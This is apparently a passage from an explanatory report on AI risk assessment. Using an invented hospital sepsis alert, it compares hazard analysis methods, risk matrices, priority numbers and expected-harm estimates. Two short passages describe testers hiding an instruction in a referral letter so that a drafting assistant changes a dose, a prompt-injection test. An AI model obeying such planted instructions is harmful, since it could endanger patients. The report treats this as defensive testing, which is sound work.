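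For R1, STPA also shows that the fifteen-minute check alerts the IT desk but nothing alerts the nurses, who take silence as a good sign for as long as the repair lasts. Google had a similar problem in 2021. One of its programs automatically reduced the computing quota of services that seemed to use less than their share, and it received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low. The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could stop it, but nobody received notice that it was pending. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage, even though the program had worked as designed. Google's engineers say they now often find that such feedback paths are less well understood than the paths that carry instructions.

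In the PHASE study, Rismani and colleagues examined a real system that predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies at a hospital in the Netherlands. At the time, it was running in the background without influencing care. They listed 12 unsafe control actions in its clinical use, and their loss scenarios include alarm fatigue, in which frequent low-value alarms lead clinicians to ignore or disable the system. They also analysed how the training data were collected and found a hazard that a test of the finished model could easily miss. Some measurements might have been taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to detect that suspicion and score well in testing, but only flag cases the doctor already suspected.

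### The dialysis patients

Ten of the 100 patients who develop sepsis in the invented hospital each month are on dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. The alert catches four of those ten, compared with 66 of the other 90. One month is too short to judge by, but over a year the alert catches 48 of 120 dialysis patients (40%) and 792 of the 1,080 others (73%). One reason for the gap is creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A rise in creatinine often means that sepsis is damaging the kidneys, but in dialysis patients the level is always high, though it drops after each session, so it does little to help the model detect sepsis. Lower sensitivity for dialysis patients is therefore risk R3.

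Neither FMEA nor STPA leads an analyst directly to R3. An FMEA row begins with a failure, and if the specification only requires the model to catch 70% of cases overall, a model that does so has not failed. Khlaaf warns about this when she distinguishes safety from doing what the designers intended, because a system can meet its specification and still injure people. STPA does have a cell for the problem, "no warning, though the patient has sepsis", but an analyst has to think of adding "and is on dialysis". For that, someone on the team needs to know about creatinine or have a reason to test the model on separate groups of patients.

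### Other places to look

A published list of risks could supply that reason. The best known is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that gathers risks from many earlier frameworks and sorts them by cause and subject. One of its categories is unequal performance across groups. A team that went through the list would have to ask which groups of patients the alert serves badly, but they couldn't learn from the list that they should look at dialysis. Khlaaf likewise complains that general catalogues of harms don't show which harms apply to a given system, how likely they are or how to find them.

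Lists of risks for one kind of product are more specific. In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) derived 22 risk factors from 37 real and fictional identification products. One factor is using biometrics where a card would do. They then used the list in ten product reviews at Google. They call it robust and helpful, though they did not measure how many risks reviewers would have found without it.

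Their work also supports having several people search separately. Four experts scored each of the 37 cases independently before discussing their scores. They disagreed mostly because they had different priorities or because someone had missed a risk, and seldom because they held different beliefs about the facts. After discussion, reviewers with outlying scores often revised them towards higher risk. If the experts had discussed each case before scoring it, they might have settled on the lower score without learning what one of them had seen.

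Incident databases record what has already gone wrong. The largest public collection for AI, the AI Incident Database, held 649 incidents in March 2024, drawn from 3,412 reports, many of them in the news. These databases can show that a harm is real, but they over-represent harms that somebody noticed and blamed on a machine. If a sepsis alert fails to go off and the patient dies, for example, the death is recorded as sepsis, not as a failure of the alert. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence that a problem is rare. The database also can't be used to work out how often harm occurs, because nobody counts the uses that went well.

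In adversarial testing, people try to make a system misbehave. A tester could hide an instruction in a referral letter and see whether the hospital's drafting assistant changes a dose. This is the best way to find weaknesses that an attacker would exploit. However, Khlaaf points out that security work protects a system from its surroundings, while safety work keeps the system from harming them. The nurses can grow tired of the sepsis alert without any attack, so a tester looking for attacks would probably miss R2.

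The people affected by a system know things its builders don't. Woodruff and colleagues describe refugee camps where people scan their irises to receive food and cash. The company behind the technology promoted it as secure and quick, while refugee advocates objected to a permanent database of identifiers for vulnerable people. In the invented hospital, a nurse on the kidney ward might mention that the alert "never goes off for our patients", which would be enough to prompt the yearly count. But consultation depends on who is invited, and it misses harms that people can't observe. A dialysis patient whose sepsis went undetected can't know that the alert would have caught it in someone else.

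The hospital now has three risks to take to its reviewers.

| Risk | How it leads to harm | Where the search found it |
|---|---|---|
| R1: a laboratory data feed that fails unnoticed | The model scores patients on missing or old results, staff take the silence as reassuring, and treatment starts late | FMEA found the failure that no check covers; STPA found that nobody tells the ward |
| R2: staff who stop acting on alerts | After many false alarms, staff leave correct alerts unanswered, and treatment starts late | STPA |
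| R3: lower sensitivity for dialysis patients | The model misses six of ten sepsis cases in this group, compared with 24 of 90 in the others | A list of risks, a nurse's remark and a count by patient group |

### Evidence for hazard analysis

Most of the evidence that hazard analysis is worth the effort comes from organisations that chose to use it. In a pilot that Google published in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. An estimate based on the defects they found was that the same analysis, done at the outset, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. By the end of 2024, according to the USENIX article, Google's engineers had analysed some of the company's most complex systems, spending a few engineer-weeks on each, and had found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to an outage.

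These figures show that STPA can produce a long list of scenarios with modest effort, but not how many of them would ever have happened, or what the same engineers would have found in the same time by another method. The judgement about the four incidents was also made in hindsight, when it is easy to see which finding would have mattered. And the engineers were protecting software services, whose failures are quick to detect and well recorded, whereas a hospital may not detect missed sepsis quickly or record it well.

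*STPA for Program Management* (2025), a conference presentation, describes an even smaller analysis, in which two facilitators and one programme owner examined a programme that curated training material on generative AI. They met for about an hour a week over four months, some 50 hours in total. The presenters called their results accurate but not exhaustive. That may be acceptable for a tier 2 system, as long as the reviewers know that the search was partial.

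Spreading the skill has proved harder. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that two days were too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, mainly because beginners struggle to choose the right level of detail. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the people who registered came. Most who attended enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. Google responded with short recordings and homework, so that engineers would start on their own system while they learned. Since Google had trouble despite its engineering talent, a hospital should expect to need an experienced facilitator.

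For machine learning, the main test is PHASE itself. Rismani and colleagues analysed three systems: the Dutch sepsis predictor, an insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm, and text-to-image platforms. They prepared differently for each. For the sepsis predictor they relied on a meeting with the developers and a published article, while for the image platforms they used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The lead author carried out the analyses, and experts and co-authors then checked them. The team also improved the guideline using feedback from teaching it to graduate students and presenting it at workshops. These analyses show that the steps can be applied to quite different kinds of model, but not that a second analyst would produce the same list. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and suggest that several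 people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

Few studies compare the two procedures directly. The same team tried both on image generators and concluded that STPA gave a more structured search and included hazards from the system's surroundings, such as how a company organises its development work. Machine-learning practitioners whom the researchers consulted about both procedures particularly liked that STPA starts from harms and maps how a complex system behaves. These are informed opinions, though the researchers have an interest in the method, and neither group counted the real hazards that each procedure missed.

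*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that earlier research found STPA potentially useful but too slow for teams that release software quickly, and that developers often lack the safety expertise it requires. A sensible compromise for a hospital is to use FMEA on the data feeds, servers and pagers, where technical staff can fill in most of the rows themselves, and reserve a safety expert's time for an STPA of how staff and committees use the alert.

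### Language models that propose risks

Hong and colleagues suggest having a language model do much of the work while people make the important choices. Their example is a simple assistant that recommends hiking trails. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model much weaker than those available today, to list 20 groups of stakeholders, then 145 losses, then 1,159 hazards. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not have thought of some hazards, such as the assistant recommending a trail in an ecologically sensitive area or in dangerous conditions.

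The paper's example illustrates its position but doesn't test how many of the 50 hazards are real or how many are missing. The model produced the list with little effort, but people still had to decide which hazards mattered. PHASE limits a first analysis to ten losses and six hazards because people have to think about each one. If three people each spent fifteen minutes on each of 50 hazards, they would need about 38 hours in total, not much less than the 50 hours of the small analysis described above. For their illustration, the researchers developed safeguards against three hazards, which concerned personalisation, monitoring and the withdrawal of consent, but not against dangerous trails.

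Model cards are short documents in which developers state a model's uses and limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, collected about 461,000 of them from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of another card's. The researchers built a tool to draft better sections. It takes a description of a model and searches 2,672 cards with distinct text and the 649 incidents mentioned earlier. It retrieves the risk sections of the most similar models, along with descriptions of similar incidents. GPT-4o then rewrites the retrieved text as short statements of risk, links them to likely uses and suggests safeguards.

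To check the content, Rao and colleagues compared the tool's proposals with the risks listed in 215 popular cards that were generally written with care. They counted a proposal as correct if a program that measures similarity of meaning scored it above 0.6 against a risk on the card. They chose this threshold by comparing the program's scores with their own judgements. They then calculated recall, the share of the card's risks that the tool found, and precision, the share of the tool's proposals that were on the card. Both measures treat the card as a complete list of risks, which it isn't. A serious risk that the developers forgot would be counted as incorrect if the tool proposed it, and would have no effect on the score if the tool missed it too.

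Of 50 developers who had to argue for adopting a model in a hiring application, 74% preferred the tool's report to an ordinary model card. In a later study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for tasks in the media industry, and the report led them to justify their choice better and decide more cautiously. But the readers had no list of correct risks to check the report against, so their preference is weak evidence that it had found the right ones. The tool also gives priority to risks that have already caused a recorded incident. R3 would rank low under that rule, because missed sepsis is rarely recorded in an incident database.

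Other researchers have had language models carry out STPA itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error, and a language model fills them in. When applied to itself, the system listed 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions, each linked to a hazard and to a safety requirement. The software guarantees these links, so they aren't evidence that the analysis was thorough. The model also filled every slot without marking any as "not applicable", whereas human analysts usually find some that are. In a worked example from PHASE, about a judge entering data into a program that predicts reoffending, two of the four types of error don't apply. The model therefore probably invented a few of the 156 unsafe control actions.

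Of the 156 safety requirements, 118 cited a reference that a reader could check and 38 cited none, because the system's rules require the model to leave a gap rather than make up a source. The same researchers ran ordinary STPA with models from five companies on three hardware systems, and the thoroughness of the results varied more than threefold between companies. A hospital that used only one model could not tell where its results fell in that range, because the table would look complete regardless.

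Gaps in a model's list of hazards are hard to notice. Broken code fails when someone runs it, but nothing in a list of 50 hazards shows whether the model left out three others. Hong and colleagues want people to supervise the important steps, but reviewers catch bad entries more easily than missing ones.

The hospital can make risks missing from the model's list somewhat easier to catch. Its team can write its own list before reading the model's, so that the model's list doesn't limit the discussion. The team can also test the model on known risks by giving it a description of the sepsis alert that leaves out the repeated results, the ignored alerts and the dialysis patients, then checking which of the three it lists. If the model misses the dialysis risk (R3), the team should search the other patient groups by hand. Finding all three would show that the model can find risks the hospital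 already knows about, but would be weaker evidence that it can find others.

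## Estimating, ranking and accepting risks

The team at the invented hospital doesn't have time to work on all its risks at once, so it has to rank R1 (the laboratory feed), R2 (ignored alerts) and R3 (dialysis patients). For each one, the team estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, then combines the two. There are four common ways to do this.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
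| Risk matrix | Find the cell where a likelihood category meets a severity category | A level, such as low, medium or high |
| Risk priority number (RPN) | Severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection, each rated from 1 to 10 | A number from 1 to 1,000 |
| Weighted score | Multiply each rating by a weight and add the results | A number on the same scale as the ratings |
| Expected harm | Events per year × people harmed per event | People harmed per year |

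Matrices, priority numbers and weighted scores use only ratings, which a group can often produce in an afternoon. To calculate expected harm, a hospital needs real quantities and may have to estimate some of them from very little data.

### Risk matrices

The designer of a risk matrix assigns a level to every cell before anyone places a risk in it. In the invented hospital, R2 and R3 would probably both fall in the cell for frequent events with major consequences, and so be rated high. R1 happens about once in two years, so it might be rated medium.

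R1's level depends on what the team counts as an event. A feed failure is rare, but it could leave 24 patients without their warning. If the team counts missed patients instead, the same risk produces one a month on average. The team can therefore put R1 in the cell for rare catastrophes or the cell for regular harm to one person, and the two cells may have different levels.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and then examined their mathematics. He found that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix will seldom show clearly and correctly which is the larger, in some cases for fewer than one pair in ten. A matrix can give very different risks the same level or rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and two users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

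Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the simple case Cox used to show this. A four-cell matrix rates likelihood and severity as high or low. Two high ratings make a high risk, two low ratings make a low risk, and one of each makes a medium risk. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, that "high" starts at 0.5, and that likelihood = 0.75 − severity, so more severe events are less likely.

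| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

B is more than twice as large as A or C but ranks below both. Under this formula, every low risk has a product of at least 0.125 and every medium risk has a smaller one, so other examples would give the same result. A team choosing between a medium and a low risk would pick the larger one half the time by tossing a coin, but never by following the matrix. This is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such risks. These risks are common because organisations work hardest to prevent the most severe events, which makes those events rarer.

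Cox also worked out how to avoid the worst reversals, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. At a minimum, every risk rated high should be larger than every risk rated low, so no high cell can share an edge with a low one. The four-cell matrix above meets this requirement but still misranks the medium risks.

### The case for keeping matrices

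Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as the argument requires. Even so, every infection rated medium on the matrix had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low. The researchers found a reversed ranking only after adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. However, the largest risk in the low category was a thousand times the smallest. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

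This is reassuring, but the test was easy. None of the infections reached the top levels of the matrix, so the researchers could only compare low with medium. Each category on their scales was also about ten times the one before, which suits risks that vary this widely better than equal steps would.

Other defenders argue that matrices help people discuss and communicate risks. Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, says that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and promotes robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He accepts that it can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. He also argues that the critics' findings hold mainly within the scope of their studies, because a poorly defined matrix examined without its inputs doesn't reflect real use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends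 matrices as a quick way to show senior managers the main risks without giving them too much detail.

These are good reasons to use a matrix in a workshop, but they don't answer Cox's point about ranking, since a good discussion can still end with the smaller risk in the higher category. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further than Cox and argues for replacing the categories with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The hospital could use a matrix to set aside clearly trivial risks and estimate the rest in numbers.

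### The risk priority number

The invented hospital's team calculates the RPN, the usual score in an FMEA. It gives R1 the highest severity because one failure affects many patients, and it rates R2 as fairly easy to detect because an audit of responses would reveal it.

| Risk | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: feed fails unnoticed | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
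| R2: staff stop acting on alerts | 8 | 7 | 4 | 224 |
| R3: lower sensitivity for dialysis patients | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |

R3 comes first and R1 last, but a one-point change in a single rating can change the order. If one member persuades the team to rate R1's difficulty of detection 9 instead of 8, its RPN rises to 243 and it passes R2. If the team instead raises R1's occurrence rating from 3 to 4, its RPN rises to 288 and it moves from last to first. Raising any rating by one point adds the product of the other two to the RPN, so a one-point change in the lowest rating has the largest effect.

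Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, trace the problem to the ratings, which are ordinal. They put things in order without measuring the distance between them, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. For example, staff ignore correct alerts (R2) every week and the feed fails (R1) once in two years, so R2 is over a hundred times as frequent, but its occurrence rating of 7 is little more than twice R1's rating of 3.

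The scores are also unevenly spread. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible, and some of them can result from 24 different combinations of ratings. A failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 6 for detection scores 60, as does one rated 2, 5 and 6. A rare failure that kills someone could therefore rank the same as a minor one that happens regularly.

### Agreement between FMEA teams

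Flawed ratings would do less damage if different teams gave the same ones. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) tested whether teams agree by having two teams from the same English hospital trust analyse the same process, the use of two antibiotics, under the same rules.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures listed | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest and highest RPN | 12 and 168 | 32 and 576 |
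| Total RPN of the 17 failures on both lists | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failures with an RPN of 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

No failure appeared in both teams' top five, so the teams would have spent their money on different problems. This can't be explained by one team scoring everything about four times higher, which would have left the order unchanged. Difficulty of detection accounted for much of the gap in scores. Team 2's total for all its failures was 3.2 times Team 1's, but only 1.7 times without the detection ratings. This was one comparison on one topic, and one team had four pharmacists while the other had two pharmacists and a laboratory manager.

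Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those were missed doses. The teams' probability ratings also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. Staff report failures inconsistently, so this mismatch doesn't show that the teams were wrong, but the clinicians' failure to list missed doses is harder to excuse.

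Studies in radiotherapy, where this kind of analysis is common, also found disagreement. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that at one British centre, individuals' ratings differed by more than five points on at least one scale for 17 of 34 failures, before the raters met to settle the scores. In Singapore, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three physicists agreed well on severity (0.83 to 0.95). Their agreement on difficulty of detection was 0.95 for one stage of treatment, but it fell to 0.39 when three radiation therapists added their ratings. The therapists operate the machines, so they may have differed from the physicists on which errors someone would notice. High agreement within one profession may only reflect shared assumptions.

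Discussion reduces disagreement between raters to some extent. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) had nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres rate 63 failures. Their ratings moved closer together after they rewrote vague failures as concrete scenarios, but they still disagreed most about how difficult the failures were to detect.

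The same group tried a newer method from the car industry called action priority. It replaces multiplication with a look-up table in which severity counts most and detection least. In their main analysis, the table selected seven failures as high-risk, while the older method selected those seven and 23 more. The researchers found the table easier to use and less sensitive to differences in scoring. The second claim is somewhat doubtful, because when they used the highest rating anyone had given, the table selected 38 failures instead of seven, while the older method still selected 30. The study had no accident records to show which list was better.

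Teams must then decide which scores are high enough to require action. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, reviewed 62 studies and found no standard cut-off. The most common was an RPN above 100, but ten studies set it lower, six set it at 150 or more, and others took the ten highest scores or the top 20%. R1, R2 and R3 would all count as high-risk with a cut-off of 200, but none would with the cut-off of 300 that one study used. The reviewers warn against comparing RPNs between sites, so a hospital shouldn't use another's cut-off.

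### Weighted scores

A weighted score adds ratings instead of multiplying them, and lets an organisation choose how much each one counts. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use one to rank the failures found when language models test other language models:

Risk score = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

Blast radius is how widely the damage could spread, and reproducibility is how reliably the failure recurs. Severity, blast radius and reproducibility are each scored from 1 to 5. Confidence, scored from 0 to 1, is the judging model's certainty about its verdict. A score of 4.2 or more gets the top priority, P0. P1 starts at 3.2 and P2 at 2.0, and anything lower is P3. The researchers present these weights and cutoffs as one possible policy, and suggest that a consumer product might give severity more weight.

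Suppose the hospital's testers hide an instruction in a referral letter, and the drafting assistant changes a dose in a way that could kill the patient. They rate this 5 for severity, 1 for blast radius and 1 for reproducibility, with a confidence of 0.8. The score is 3.0, or P2. They also find that the assistant misspells the hospital's name in every letter. They rate this 1 for severity, 5 for blast radius and 5 for reproducibility, with full confidence. The score is 3.6, or P1, so the misspelling ranks above the dose error.

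Adding ratings together allows high scores on minor factors to make up for low severity. Setting a minimum priority for any finding that could involve deaths would prevent this. Leaving confidence out of the score would also help, since doubt about a serious finding is a reason to investigate it sooner. The formula also omits how often the triggering conditions arise in real use, so the result is a priority for follow-up, not an estimate of harm.

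### Probabilities from little data

The team needs frequencies to calculate expected harm, and the hospital's own records are usually the best source. If two years of logs contain one unnoticed feed failure, the estimated rate is one every two years, but because that rests on a single event, the usual 95% range runs from about one in 80 years to nearly three a year. The team could learn more from near misses, such as passwords renewed just before they expired, and from failures of similar feeds.

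Records of caught errors can also help to estimate how many went uncaught. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, did this at a cancer clinic that checks each treatment plan twice. Over 2,358 plans, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two more:

- Share of errors that one check catches = 1 − 2/8 = 75%
- Total errors = 8² / (8 − 2) = about 11

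About one error therefore got past both checks. The total is roughly 0.5% of plans, three times the 0.15% that an expert panel estimated for clinics in general. The method assumes both checks are equally good. If some errors are hard for anyone to spot, both checks will miss them and the true total will be higher. The invented hospital could use the same calculation for discharge letters if a doctor and then a pharmacist checked each one.

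The team should estimate how often a model will be used in conditions that make it fail, because a model has no failure rate like that of a hardware part. This is easy for R3 because the hospital knows that about 120 dialysis patients a year develop sepsis.

The alert's performance for dialysis patients is harder to estimate. It caught 48 of 120 (40%) in the hospital's count, but the group is small and came to the team's attention partly because a nurse had noticed a problem. Groups singled out for a bad result often have a better result in the next count. Statisticians allow for this by moving the estimate towards the average, for example by adding imaginary patients for whom the alert performs as well as it does overall. If the team adds 60, of whom the alert catches 42, the total becomes 90 of 180, or 50%. On that estimate, the alert catches five of the ten dialysis patients with sepsis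 each month and 65 of the other 90 patients with sepsis, or 72%.

How many imaginary patients to add is a judgement. Creatinine gives a medical reason to believe the gap is real, so a team could justify adding fewer, which would keep the estimate closer to 40%.

Where there are no records, the team has to ask experts. The experts should give their estimates separately before discussing them, as Woodruff and colleagues' reviewers did with their scores. They should give a range in numbers, because words such as "occasional" are too vague. In an example Khlaaf gives, "occasional" covers everything from one in a thousand to one in ten.

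### Expected harm for R1, R2 and R3

The team can now count extra untreated cases, meaning patients with sepsis who would normally benefit from the alert but don't because of the risk in question. The alert normally catches 840 of the 1,200 sepsis cases each year.

| Risk | Assumption | Calculation | Extra untreated cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Sensitivity falls from 70% to 35% for three weeks, once every two years | 69 cases × 35% ÷ 2 | About 12 |
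| R2 | Staff act on 70% of alerts instead of 90% | 840 correct alerts × 20% | 168 |
| R3 | The alert catches 50% of dialysis patients with sepsis, against 72% of others | 120 cases × 22% | About 27 |

R2 ranked second by RPN, barely ahead of R1. It ranks first by expected harm, with six times as much as R3 and 14 times as much as R1. Its RPN was low mainly because the team rated it as easy to detect. Easy detection only helps if someone looks, and the hospital's committee counts alerts but not responses to them.

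These figures are rough. Doctors may recognise and treat some of the cases without the alert. The figures for R1 and R3 are also slightly too high, because staff already ignore 10% of alerts. The figure of 168 cases for R2 applies only if the fall in responses happens and lasts all year. If the team puts the chance of this at 25%, R2 falls to 42 cases and still ranks first. It would drop below R3 only if the chance were less than about 16%.

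The order of R1 and R3 is less certain. Depending on how often the feed fails, R1 could cause anywhere from less than one case a year to about 67. R3 would cause 40 if the team used the raw figures of 40% for dialysis patients and 73% for the others. The hospital can be fairly confident that R2 is the largest risk, but it has too little data to rank the other two firmly.

### What the count leaves out

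Even exact figures would not settle which risk matters most. R1 averages 12 cases a year, but there may be years with none and then 24 within three weeks. Intensive care might cope with one more late case a month but not with 24 at once. A hospital may also reasonably care more about avoiding a disaster than the average implies, because a disaster could destroy trust in the alert and so cause R2.

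R3 affects only dialysis patients. R2 adds 14 untreated cases for every 100 patients with sepsis, while R3 adds 22 for every 100 dialysis patients with sepsis. R3 is therefore the larger risk for a dialysis patient, although it adds far fewer untreated cases in total. Dialysis patients also face R1 and R2.

The largest risk isn't always the one to work on first. Cox argues that the categories in a risk matrix can't guide spending, because they don't show what a safeguard costs or how much risk it removes. Suppose a technician could add a check on the age of laboratory results (R1) in two days, while reducing false alarms (R2) would take six months. The hospital should add the check immediately, even though R1 has the lowest expected harm, and start on R2 at the same time.

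### Acceptability criteria

A ranking shows which risks are larger, but even the smallest may be too large to accept, so an organisation also needs acceptability criteria. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard makes management responsible for the policy for setting these criteria, and defines top management as the people who direct and control the provider at the highest level. In the invented hospital, this would be the executive board. The alert's developers can advise on what is achievable, but they shouldn't decide how many missed patients are tolerable.

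The board might set these limits:

| Invented criterion | Result before new safeguards |
|---|---|
| No single risk may cause more than 20 extra untreated cases a year | R1 passes with 12; R2 and R3 fail |
| No single event may cause more than 15 | R1 fails with 24 |
| Sensitivity for any patient group may be at most 10 percentage points below that for other patients | R3 fails with a gap of 22 |

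With only the first limit, the board would have accepted R1. The other two limits cover concentrated harm and unequal treatment, which a yearly total does not show.

The board also has to decide whether to compare the best estimate or the upper end of the range with the limit. R1 passes the first limit on its best estimate of 12 but fails on its upper end of 67. Using the upper end is stricter and gives the team a reason to collect better data. Either way, the board should choose before it sees the results, because a later choice could greatly change the outcome. For example, raising the cut-off from 168 to 200 would have removed every failure from the list of Shebl's Team 1.

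The limits need a justification. CEN-CENELEC expects providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which means accepted good practice. A hospital therefore wouldn't have to match a research prototype, but it would struggle to justify 70% sensitivity if ordinary alerts caught 85% of cases.

The draft also provides for updating the criteria, which will be necessary if ordinary alerts improve. To prevent abuse, the board could record the old limit, the new limit and the reason for the change, and require reviewers' approval for any relaxation that would let a failed system pass.

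### Overall residual risk

Suppose the hospital adds three safeguards. A check on the age of results shortens an unnoticed feed failure from three weeks to two days, which leaves about one case a year from R1. Monthly reports on how staff respond keep the share of alerts they act on at 88%, which leaves 17 cases from R2. A lower threshold for dialysis patients raises sensitivity for that group to 65%, which leaves nine cases from R3. Each risk now meets all three criteria, but together they leave 27 cases a year. If the board had set a limit of 25 for the whole system, the alert would still exceed it.

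A risk matrix would not show this, because it has no rule for how many low risks make a medium one. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment techniques that lists this among the method's limitations. A reviewer who sees three risks rated low can't tell from the matrix whether the combined risk is acceptable.

Simple addition has limits because safeguards affect one another. The lower threshold for dialysis patients will produce more false alarms on the kidney ward, where staff may then respond to fewer alerts. The sum also leaves out any risk nobody has found. The hospital can check for both problems by measuring the share of sepsis patients for whom staff act on a correct alert, which was 63% before the safeguards. If that share falls and none of the listed risks explains it, something is missing from the list.

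ISO 14971, the medical device standard, also requires the overall residual risk to be weighed against the system's benefit. Switching the alert off would remove all 27 extra cases, but also the 63 correct alerts a month that staff act on. A board that looked only at the limit of 25 could withdraw a system that does far more good than harm. When a system exceeds the limit, the board would do better to demand further safeguards or restrict the alert's use, and to compare the result with care without the alert.

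### Rights on a severity scale

Harms to fundamental rights are harder to rate from 1 to 10 than injuries are. When doctors paste patient notes into the invented hospital's drafting assistant, the supplier may receive details that patients never agreed to share. Most patients might rate this as minor, but a patient whose notes mention HIV or an abortion might rate it close to the top of the scale, so an average would not reflect either view.

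The law also treats rights differently from injuries. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on privacy must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, while the ban on torture allows no exceptions. An unlawful interference doesn't become lawful because it is unlikely or has few victims, so multiplying a severity rating by a likelihood can give the wrong answer. CEN-CENELEC covers rights in a separate annex, with one part on how their protection varies and another on criteria for deciding when interferences with them are acceptable.

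R3 involves both kinds of harm. The hospital could eliminate the gap between dialysis patients and everyone else by making the alert catch only 50% of sepsis cases in both groups. That would satisfy a rule requiring equal sensitivity, but about 240 more cases a year would go untreated. A rule that counted only total untreated cases would let the hospital leave dialysis patients with a worse alert whenever improving it for others saved more people. The board needs limits on both the gap and total harm, and has to decide in advance what happens when they conflict.

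For many rights, comparing designs is more useful than assigning a score. Woodruff and colleagues pair each of their risk factors with a safer alternative and ask whether the product could use it. For the refugee camps, they suggest that a code might work well enough without the risks of a database of iris scans. The hospital could ask whether the drafting assistant needs patients' names, or whether it could run on the hospital's own computers. If a less intrusive design would work as well, the reviewers can require it without first agreeing on how severe the loss of privacy would be.

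## Documents that record the risks

Reviewers at the invented hospital weren't there when the team found and rated R1, R2 and R3, so they learn about these risks mainly from documents. Document formats differ mostly in what they describe: the data, the model, the whole system, one use of the system, its risks, or the argument that it is safe enough. A reviewer who receives only one document can read it closely and still miss a risk. R2, for example, arises on the wards, so it would probably not appear in a document about the model.

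### Data, models and systems

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet of its test results and operating limits. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, which uses it suits and who maintains it. A datasheet for the sepsis alert could show how many dialysis patients the training data included, and whether doctors had measured lactate only in patients they already suspected of having sepsis.

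Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. A card has fields for intended uses, training and test data, performance measures, results for separate groups, ethical considerations and known limits. R3 would appear under the results for separate groups, but only if the developers had tested the model on dialysis patients.

FactSheets, which IBM researchers proposed in 2018, cover a whole AI service, which may contain several models. The supplier declares the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins, much as a manufacturer declares that a product meets a standard. Meta published a system card in 2022 to explain how several models together choose what people see on Instagram. OpenAI and other developers now also use the name "system cards" for the long risk reports they publish with new models.

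### One use at a time

A model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act requires documentation of impacts for a specific use, and describes a use by five components: purpose, deployer, subjects (the people affected), capability and domain. When doctors in the invented hospital began to draft discharge letters with the office assistant, the purpose, subjects and domain changed, because the assistant went from writing notes about meetings to writing medical instructions for patients. The deployer and capability stayed the same, and the model card would not have changed either.

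Isabelle Hupont and colleagues proposed use cards, which list a system's intended use, the people it affects and the United Nations development goals it supports, among other things.

An impact assessment also includes an evaluation of the risks and proposed safeguards. Microsoft published a template for one in 2022, with parts for system information, risks, mitigation measures and a summary of impact. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve, and what to write down about the system, its setting, the people affected and the likely benefits and harms. It contains only recommendations, so an organisation can follow it loosely.

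Bogucka and colleagues cite research reporting that regulators and civil society groups often find that the technical detail in such documents doesn't match the decisions they have to make. Bogucka's team therefore designed a shorter card and tested it against a full report.

### Risks, safeguards and the argument for safety

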